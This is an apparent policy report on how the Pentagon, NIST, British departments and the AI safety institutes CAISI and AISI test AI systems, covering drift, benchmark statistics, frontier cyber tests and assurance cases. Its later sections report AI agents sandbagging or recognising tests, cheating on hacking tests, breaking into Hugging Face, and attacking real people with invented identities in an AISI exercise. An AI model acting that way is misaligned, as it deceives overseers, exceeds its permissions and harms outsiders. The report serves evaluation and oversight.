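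In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year. No update had been reported by early December. The Pentagon may have issued it without public disclosure, which is how it approved its revised targeting doctrine in April.

That doctrine looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If that changed, earlier test results would no longer apply, even if the software stayed the same. An analyst can work with a program that gets five out of six marks wrong, but if the program started attacks on its own, a person would have to stop almost all of them in time.

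### Monitoring in service

A system's performance can decline after deployment, even if its software stays the same, because the conditions around it change. Testers call this *drift*. For example, the lorries may get a new paint scheme, or the army may move north. The American manual requires a plan for monitoring the system and criteria for when to test it again. It also requires testers to support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In Britain, teams must monitor the system's performance and check that it is still operating in its approved conditions.

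The usual way to detect drift is to compare recent inputs with the data used to build and test the model. This would quickly pick up snow in the photographs, but not that the enemy had started to carry ammunition in milk lorries, because the photographs would look the same as before.

Analysts can also check whether the program's answers are right, but if they look only at marked objects, they will notice the false alarms and not the misses. In the confusion matrix, five of the 9,410 unmarked objects are lorries, so an analyst who checked 1,000 unmarked objects at random would have a 57 per cent chance of finding none. A unit could easily conclude that the program never misses. To estimate the miss rate properly, it would have to check many more unmarked objects or drive its own lorries through the area.

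Retraining the model to deal with drift can make it worse at tasks it already does well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that has learned to find lorries in snow may get worse at finding them in sand. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update.

### The gap between British rules and British practice

JSP 936 sets demanding requirements, but a cover note from November 2024 describes it as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is a realistic way to introduce new rules, but it makes requirements worded as "must" less binding. A project said to be following JSP 936 may have passed all the tests or may only have a plan to carry them out later,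 so anyone relying on that claim should ask which requirements remain unmet.

The Ministry of Defence also doubts that its test facilities can keep up with new demands. Its *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, sets out a concept called Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE). The ministry warns that satellites can now watch outdoor trials, that British ranges cannot easily reproduce the electronic interference of a modern battlefield, and that live tests of many connected systems will become too expensive to do routinely. AI makes testing harder still because some systems may need updates within minutes or hours.

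FATE proposes combining simulation, range trials, and data from exercises and real operations, and continuing to test throughout a system's life. The ministry wants testers to help improve systems as well as approve them, which it describes as a shift "from testing performance to coaching it". So far, FATE consists mostly of principles and plans for infrastructure, with no specific method for testing a trained model.

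More frequent testing would suit models that change often. The plan to rely more on simulation is riskier, because a model may respond to details that the simulation lacks, and there will be few live trials to check the simulation. Each time testers coach developers by showing them where the program failed, the developers can adjust it to pass those cases, which makes a later score on the same photographs weaker evidence. The ministry could limit this by withholding some data from the developers, as the American manual requires.

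## How NIST and UK departments test AI for civilian use

A tax office, a hospital and a housing department might buy the same chatbot for different work, so a single test would suit few of them. NIST and a group of British civil servants have therefore written methods that any organisation can adapt, and they let each organisation set most of the pass marks. NIST has also started a common test that runs every model on the same secret data.

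### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tried out an adaptable method in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots.

The chatbots had everyday tasks that stood in for more serious ones. A TV guide had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, which tested the risks of personalised answers. A trip planner had to avoid confidently stating false information. NIST calls these rules guardrails. A chatbot could also break them by withholding information it should have given.

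NIST tested the chatbots at three levels:

- In *model testing*, an engineer typically ran a fixed script. The meal planner's eight prompts were about burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease.
- In *red teaming*, people tried to make the chatbot break its guardrails, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
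- In *field testing*, people used the chatbot as an ordinary customer might and then filled in a questionnaire.

NIST's Mark Przybocki said that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about beforehand, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The field tests still differed from real use because the testers did not have to cook the meal or take the trip, so the chatbot's mistakes had no consequences for them.

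### How NIST calculates the score

Seven annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues. NIST combined their labels with the testers' questionnaire answers in a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more risk. In the pilot, the index covered only validity and reliability. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the chatbots:

| | Trip planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
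|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming: combined | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing: combined | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Total | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In model testing, which used fixed prompts, the annotators' labels gave the meal planner, for example, 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for broken guardrails, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for another item on usefulness, an average of 6.30. In field testing, the annotators' score was 3.56 and the testers' score was 2.03, an average of 2.80. The total is the score from the worst level, in this case model testing.

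In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) call this structure a measurement tree because each number summarises the ones below it. They confirm that NIST takes the maximum across the three levels and averages below that, but uses the median, or middle value, for some of the field-test data.

That exception determined the TV guide's total. Its field testers' answers produced scores of 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on one and 0 on another, so the median was 5.00 and the mean was 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, field testing would have scored about 3.46, and the total would have been red teaming's 3.55 instead of 4.29.

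The worst-level rule stops good results at two levels from hiding a bad one at the third. An average of the three levels would have given the meal planner 4.16. But the rule also lets the least dependable measurement set the total. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. They suggest that ordinary users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the model may perform poorly on automated prompts sent one at a time, or that the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The last two explanations have some support in the script, where one prompt asks whether the ingredients should have included cheese, a question that makes no sense without the previous answer.

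Averaging within each level can still hide a rare but serious failure, such as suggesting a peanut recipe to someone with a nut allergy. A department concerned about allergies would need to count such answers separately.

The total also has no pass mark. Greenberg and colleagues describe both 4.29 and 6.30 as moderate risk, and neither figure is a probability of harm. A developer could learn more from the separate items, which show what needs fixing.

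### Annotators who disagree or cannot tell

Much of the score depends on human judgement, and NIST's annotators could not always reach one. Four annotators made 964 risk assessments. In 223 of these, an earlier answer meant that the annotator was never asked whether the chatbot had broken a guardrail. In the other 741, the annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The rate of broken guardrails among these 741 was between 25 per cent, if none of the undecided cases broke one, and 40 per cent, if all of them did.

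NIST also published a smaller, "calibrated" set of answers, of which 49 (18 per cent) were "yes" and 218 were "no". Calibration usually means that annotators have agreed on how to apply a question. The lower rate of "yes" answers may be due to better agreement or a different mix of dialogues.

The annotators and the field testers also saw different problems. The TV guide's testers typically disagreed strongly that it had revealed spoilers, but they gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Its total of 4.29 therefore reflects those middling marks more than reports of spoilers. The annotators did find some broken guardrails in the same field tests. Both findings can hold because the annotators also counted cases where the guide failed to give information it should have given, and a person who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler.

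Amironesei, in *ARIA Annotation*, describes NIST's annotation scheme as an attempt to account for assessors' subjectivity. The published scores suggest that this is difficult. For superfluous information in field testing, the three chatbots scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three different products doing three different tasks are unlikely to be so similar. These scores may reflect the annotators, or how NIST converted their labels to a ten-point scale, more than the chatbots.

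NIST warns that comparing the three totals is not meaningful because each comes from a different application and task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, so they did not rank the models. The trip planner's 2.88 is therefore not evidence that it is safer than the meal planner. According to its *ARIA Program Overview*, NIST did not design the programme for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a manual that other organisations could use to plan and build their own ARIA-style evaluations.

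### The TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and invited comments until 6 October. The framework is meant to work for any kind of AI, from statistical models to agents. An organisation uses it to design a "TEVV-Athlon", which puts a system through a set of Events and Tools to collect data on Blocks. These Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST is also preparing a shorter document on TEVV that it hopes standards bodies will develop into a formal standard.

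Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages. Suppose a city housing office wants a chatbot that tells tenants whether they can claim help with their rent:

1. *Articulate and organise.* The office decides what it needs to know. Its main concern is whether tenants come away with a correct idea of what they can claim, including tenants who speak little English.
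2. *Define and construct.* It makes tenants' understanding one of its Blocks. It plans an Event in which 200 tenants use the chatbot, and a Tool, a short quiz, to check what they have understood. It also writes a script of standard questions.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the tests. The chatbot answers 95 per cent of the scripted questions correctly, but only 80 per cent of tenants pass the quiz.
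4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It looks for the reason and finds that most of the tenants who failed had irregular incomes. It decides to let the chatbot handle simple cases and to send the rest to staff.

An office that started with a ready-made benchmark might have stopped at 95 per cent. NIST's draft warns of this danger by citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. Marks, a risk consultant, has seen organisations become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He would ask what the organisation was trying to find out, why it chose those measurements, what limited the results and what it did not test.

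These questions are also worth asking about a supplier's report, but answering them takes skill that the framework cannot provide. A small office may not know how to write a fair quiz or how many tenants to recruit. It could also set an easy objective, complete all four stages and learn very little.

### What a benchmark score measures

Many organisations will still begin with an automated benchmark, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and marks the answers. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but consistent ways of making them valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance that covers language models. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers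 sent NIST their findings on the reliability of agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for the extra problems that agents raise, including how to design the software around the model and the closed environment in which testers run it.

AI 800-3, NIST's companion report on statistics from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its *generalised accuracy*, which is its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Testers often report one with the margin of error for the other.

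Suppose a benchmark for the housing chatbot has 100 questions, and the chatbot always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong. Its accuracy on those questions is 80 per cent, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample of what tenants might ask, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its generalised accuracy runs from about 71 to 87 per cent. Running the benchmark five times would produce 500 answers, and a tester who wrongly treated them as independent would report an interval of 76 to 83 per cent. But the extra runs repeat the same questions, so they provide no new information about other questions tenants might ask.

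NIST recommends a statistical model called a generalised linear mixed model. It separates variation in the difficulty of questions from variation in a language model's answers to the same question on different runs. NIST tried the method on results from 22 advanced language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

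If the benchmark's questions came from a textbook, however, no statistical model can turn the result into an estimate of how well the system would answer worried tenants who leave out many of the facts.

### A common test with secret data

Benchmarks also lose value when their questions get into a model's training data, because the model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. To address this, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Developers submit models, and other organisations supply unpublished data and a task. NIST runs every model on the same data, scores it with the same measures and keeps the data private.

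The idea suits NIST's history. The agency has run hundreds of evaluations since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*.

AITE is still small. In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) set out four phases of growth and described a launch with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to expand to hundreds of tasks and publish a leaderboard that shows the uncertainty of each score.

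Keeping test data secret makes a high score better evidence that a model can do the task, and using the same data for two models makes it fair to compare them. Neither makes the task relevant to a particular buyer. NIST's *FAQs* caution readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once there are many more tests. A housing office, for example, would learn almost nothing about its chatbot from a model's score on genomics, but it could learn more from a test supplied by a group of housing offices.

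### The British framework

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a framework, written by British civil servants, that adapts tests to the type of AI. Boban drafted it for the Cross-Government Testing Community, and testers from bodies including the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England reviewed it. The framework applies to AI that public bodies buy as well as AI they build.

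| Type of AI | What testers concentrate on | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Whether every rule is correct and complete | If income must be below £20,000, check that the system rejects exactly £20,000 |
| Machine learning | Data quality, accuracy on new cases and bias | Change the brightness of a medical image by 5 per cent and check that the result does not change radically |
| Generative | Factual accuracy, suitability and harmful content | Ask for a one-sentence summary and have people judge whether it is correct and relevant |
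| Agentic | Safe behaviour without supervision, new situations and human override | Check that a cleaning robot cleans, and does not sit by its charger because it has found a way to exploit its scoring |

The differences affect how much confidence a test can give. Suppose a benefit has two conditions, income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Testers can try an amount below, at and above each limit, which makes nine combinations. Only the combination with both amounts below their limits should qualify. If the program contains just those two rules, nine correct answers come close to proving that it applies them properly. Testers can't cover a chatbot that explains the same benefit in conversation with such a short list of cases, so they must rely on samples and human judgement.

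The framework has nine groups of tests, called modules. They cover data, basic function, fairness, explanations, robustness, speed and efficiency, integration with other systems, acceptance by users and ethical reviewers, and monitoring after launch. Departments match the depth of each to the risk. A tool that corrects typing errors can have light checks, whereas one that diagnoses illness needs exhaustive tests and perhaps an outside audit.

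Before launch, teams should also check that staff can overrule the system, shut it down and reverse its decisions. The framework suggests measuring the override rate, which is the share of the AI's decisions that staff change. It notes that a high rate may mean that the AI performs badly or that staff do not trust it. A low rate may mean that the AI performs well or that staff are missing its mistakes, and a department would need to check a sample of accepted decisions to find out which. The framework also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, which would lower the override rate even if the AI had not improved.

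Departments will also find little settled advice on monitoring deployed AI. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, found that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for it were still at an early stage.

The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", but also as a way to establish a minimum baseline for AI that affects the public. These aims are in tension. The framework includes illustrative results, such as 92 per cent accuracy against a target of 90, but sets no targets of its own. Two departments could therefore both follow it and accept very different error rates from the same chatbot. They could also use the same terms differently, because the framework mostly uses "testing" for checks on a whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it, and both meanings are narrower than usual.

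### Flexible or uniform tests

Marks considers the TEVV-Athlon's flexibility part of its value and expects auditors, executives and regulators to press for standardisation. The argument for flexibility is that a test is useful only if it resembles the work. The housing office needed to know what its tenants understood, which no national leaderboard could have measured. Flexible tests are also harder for a supplier to train for in advance.

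However, a buyer can more easily skew tests it designs itself. An office under pressure to launch a chatbot can choose questions that the chatbot answers well, or drop the test after seeing the results. People usually cite Goodhart's law against uniform tests, but it also applies to an office's own test, which can become a target for the office. Recording the objective, measures and pass mark before testing begins would make the test harder to skew, and the order of the TEVV-Athlon's stages encourages offices to do this.

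Tailored tests also make products hard to compare, since suppliers may report scores on different questions. Each office that wants a fair comparison has to pay for its own tests, and the results are of limited use to anyone else.

Przybocki told GovCIO Media & Research that NIST recognises the importance of both approaches. The two can be used together. Rules on who can claim help with rent are often the same across a country, so housing offices could share a few hundred secret questions about those rules, mark the answers in the same way and use the results to rule out weak products. Each office could then test the remaining products with its own tenants and staff. If the offices also agreed on which errors count as serious, such as telling an eligible family not to apply, they could warn each other when a product made one.

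## How governments test the most advanced models

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain test advanced general-purpose models, often before their developers release them. Unlike the civilian methods, which begin with a job that an organisation wants done, these tests mainly check whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon. A department can learn something from the results, but usually not whether a product built on the model will do its job properly.

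### How a test works

Neither body can order a company to hand over a model, so testing depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That figure does not indicate how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

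The agreements differ in scope. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on more systematic ways to test a model for unexpected behaviour and misuse. The company's agreement with AISI covers dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and research on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft says it is taking part because governments have national security expertise that companies lack. It does not promise in the announcement to delay a model that does badly.

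Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives the testers access, sometimes for only a few days. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI ran one of its tests 12 times, and at a typical 15.4 hours per run, these would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. A short window leaves little time to investigate a surprising result, and the developer may still change the model before release.

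Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The public version is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters may block them. These safeguards interfere with measuring ability, because a model that refuses to answer 50 questions about making a toxin scores zero, as does one that knows nothing about toxins. Officials need to tell the two apart because a user may find a way around the refusals.

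The testers then choose which capabilities to examine. AISI's published work covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, agents' abilities, and the strength of developers' safeguards. CAISI can bring in evaluators from across government through a group of specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can presumably use secret knowledge that they could not put in a public test.

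Testers also have to try hard to get a model's best performance, which evaluators call *capability elicitation*. They may reword prompts, supply better tools or let the model work for longer. AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model may therefore score low only because the tester stopped it too soon.

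After the tests, the developer hears what the testers found and decides what to do about it. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company may strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or do nothing. It may also compare the findings with its own rules. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had outside evidence to draw on, but it set this threshold itself, decided that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra met it, and chose to release them with safeguards.

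Britain publishes some of this evidence, but the public now sees very little from the United States because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP report in La Nación. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the President could bring CAISI more money and influence. Outsiders cannot tell which view is right while the findings stay private.

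### AISI's hardest network

AISI's best-known result comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's design and found no complete route to the target. AISI gave each model one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research, and left it to work alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run:

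| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, of a small, weakly defended company, only in April.

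Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

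The most important condition was an error in the network's setup that let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models could do from a position partly inside the network, but not whether they could have got there from outside. AISI will test the two starting points separately in future, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI's own review missed the error, which suggests that testers should have someone else check a complicated test before they rely on it.

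However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

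Haigh's reading fits the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this network at 78 per cent or more, at the conventional 95 per cent confidence level. The runs did not measure its success rate on other networks. Officials would learn more from a few runs on a second network with different defences than from another hundred on Zero Energy.

### Ability and dependability

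Zero Energy tested what a model can do. A department that wants an agent to sort complaints from the public needs to know how often the whole product gets them right, and that takes a different kind of test:

| | Testing what a model can do | Testing whether a product is dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Reduced or off | As the customer will get them |
| Tester's effort | As much as is practical | Similar to ordinary use |
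| Succeeds in 1 run out of 12 | Serious warning | Useless product |
| Succeeds in 11 runs out of 12 | Serious warning | Perhaps still not good enough |

Officials would still have had reason to worry if GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the network only once in 12 attempts, because an attacker can keep trying at $168 per attempt. An agent that sorted only one complaint in 12 correctly, however, would never be used beyond a pilot. A few runs can therefore be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, while a department may need thousands of cases to show that an agent rarely makes errors.

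Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but if it made 12, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. A tester with more time or better tools might also have got it to succeed.

Switching off safeguards also makes test results harder to reuse. Filters sometimes block legitimate requests, such as a hospital pharmacist's question about a poison. A test without filters cannot measure how often this happens, so the model's score may overstate how useful the product is.

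Departments can still use capability results in other ways, even if they aren't confident that an agent does its job well. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, which applies to a benefits office whether or not it uses AI. An office that uses an agent also has reason to limit which of the office's systems the agent can reach.

### US-UK and international cooperation

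The British and American bodies, both then called AI Safety Institutes, agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and to share research, staff and access to models. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the developers released them, and published the results in November and December 2024. The partnership has continued through changes of government, name and priorities. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

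Joint tests save money and let each team catch the other's mistakes. But a joint test is weaker evidence than two separate tests with the same result, because a fault in the shared tasks would mislead both teams. CAISI and AISI could get stronger evidence from their partnership if one of them sometimes repeated the other's test with its own tasks.

The two countries also belong to a wider network, which nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, and NIST said the aim was to explore questions of method rather than produce new safety findings. The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices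 on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members first published a list of agreed practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Their first full guidance followed in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to mark every model's answers by the same criteria. A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another, so evaluators who want to measure the most each model can do may have to adapt their prompts. They should record every change. They should also compare automated marking with human judgement on a representative sample of answers.

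This advice is sound for a narrow class of tests. The document covers existing tests with automated marking, and it leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, and how to interpret results. Zero Energy is outside its scope because AISI built the test itself and because the models acted as agents. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes members' separate writing on some of the omissions. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole system in realistic conditions, which is closer to what a buyer needs than testing the model alone. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding material that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data.

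### The voluntary US framework and the bills in Congress

The White House has been much less open than the Canadian institute recommends. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Under it, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

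The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final. The framework covers tests of hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). At that point, the administration had not released the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

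There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it is harder to see why the White House would need to hide the general procedure, such as which abilities the testers measure and who sees the results. A department that doesn't know the procedure can hear that a model "went through the federal framework" and still not know whether the model did well, or what doing well would mean.

Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary approach. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to examine them for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and could take another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out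 the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would give officials far more time than AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a dangerous model could be released by default if an understaffed agency missed its deadline. Three other proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law by early December. To use any of these powers, the government would need a test that can justify stopping a release, and a finding that a model seems safe is the hardest kind to trust.

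### Models that notice the test

One reason for that difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It could deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or follow the rules only when it appears to be observed.

In April 2026, AISI showed that an open-source agent, OpenClaw, could identify AISI by name from inside a closed test environment, even though AISI had tried to remove clues to where the agent was running. The agent also inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model is unaware of a test, though this result does not show that the agent would have changed its behaviour.

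A larger test would not solve the problem, because more trials would only make the tester more certain of the wrong figure. Suppose a model follows its rules 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate will be about 97 per cent however many tests it takes, but its rate in real use will be 90 per cent.

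Testers can respond by making the tests more realistic and by looking for signs of deception. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten ways to detect sandbagging. In this exercise, one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them. Testers can also read the record of an agent's work to see whether it gave up suspiciously early.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also undermines some findings less than others. A model cannot break into a network by pretending to be able to, so sandbagging gives no reason to doubt the successes on Zero Energy. Sandbagging could explain a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's, although nothing suggests that it did. Successes can, however, result from cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all its tests of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached the answer before they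 credit it with the skill.

### Tests that cause harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

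AISI had an incident of its own later that month. It was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in 10 of the runs had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm outside them, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

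AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It did this, and switched off the developers' filters, to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task appear to the agent impossible to finish within the rules. Some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

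Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs overall. That 21 per cent rate does not show how often the model misbehaves in general, because the conditions were unlike ordinary use and the runs were not independent, as one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that thought the people affected were part of the exercise is less alarming than one that knew they were not, though the harm to those people would have been the same.

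AISI's testers must now justify any internet access, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. In October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance urging developers to strengthen the closed environments in which they test models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

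The main argument for continuing such tests is that the behaviour might otherwise appear first in a company or government office, where nobody is looking for it. This is persuasive only if testers protect outsiders, who never agreed to take part. AISI has since used simulations to study this type of attack, and found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations are much safer than the live internet, but a model may recognise them as tests more easily.

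## When test results justify confidence in a deployed system

A test result describes what a system did with particular inputs on particular days. An official deciding whether to deploy the system needs to know what it will do later, with other inputs and other users. No test can measure that directly, so someone has to argue from the test results to what the system will do once deployed.

An *assurance case* sets out that argument so that other people can check it. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case. Britain was the first country to introduce safety cases formally, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of development until the system goes out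 of service. The Department of Defense also recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

### One claim and how it fails

Part of an assurance case for the program that looks for lorries in drone photographs might read as follows:

- *Claim.* The program will find at least nine in ten of the lorries that use the enemy's desert supply road by day this summer.
- *Evidence.* Testers ran the program on 1,000 new photographs, each containing one lorry, and it found 960 of the lorries.
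- *Argument.* The test photographs show the same kind of desert in the same light, from the same camera and height, and the army will use the version that the testers examined. The program's true success rate on such photographs is very probably above 94 per cent, so it should exceed 90 per cent on the road.

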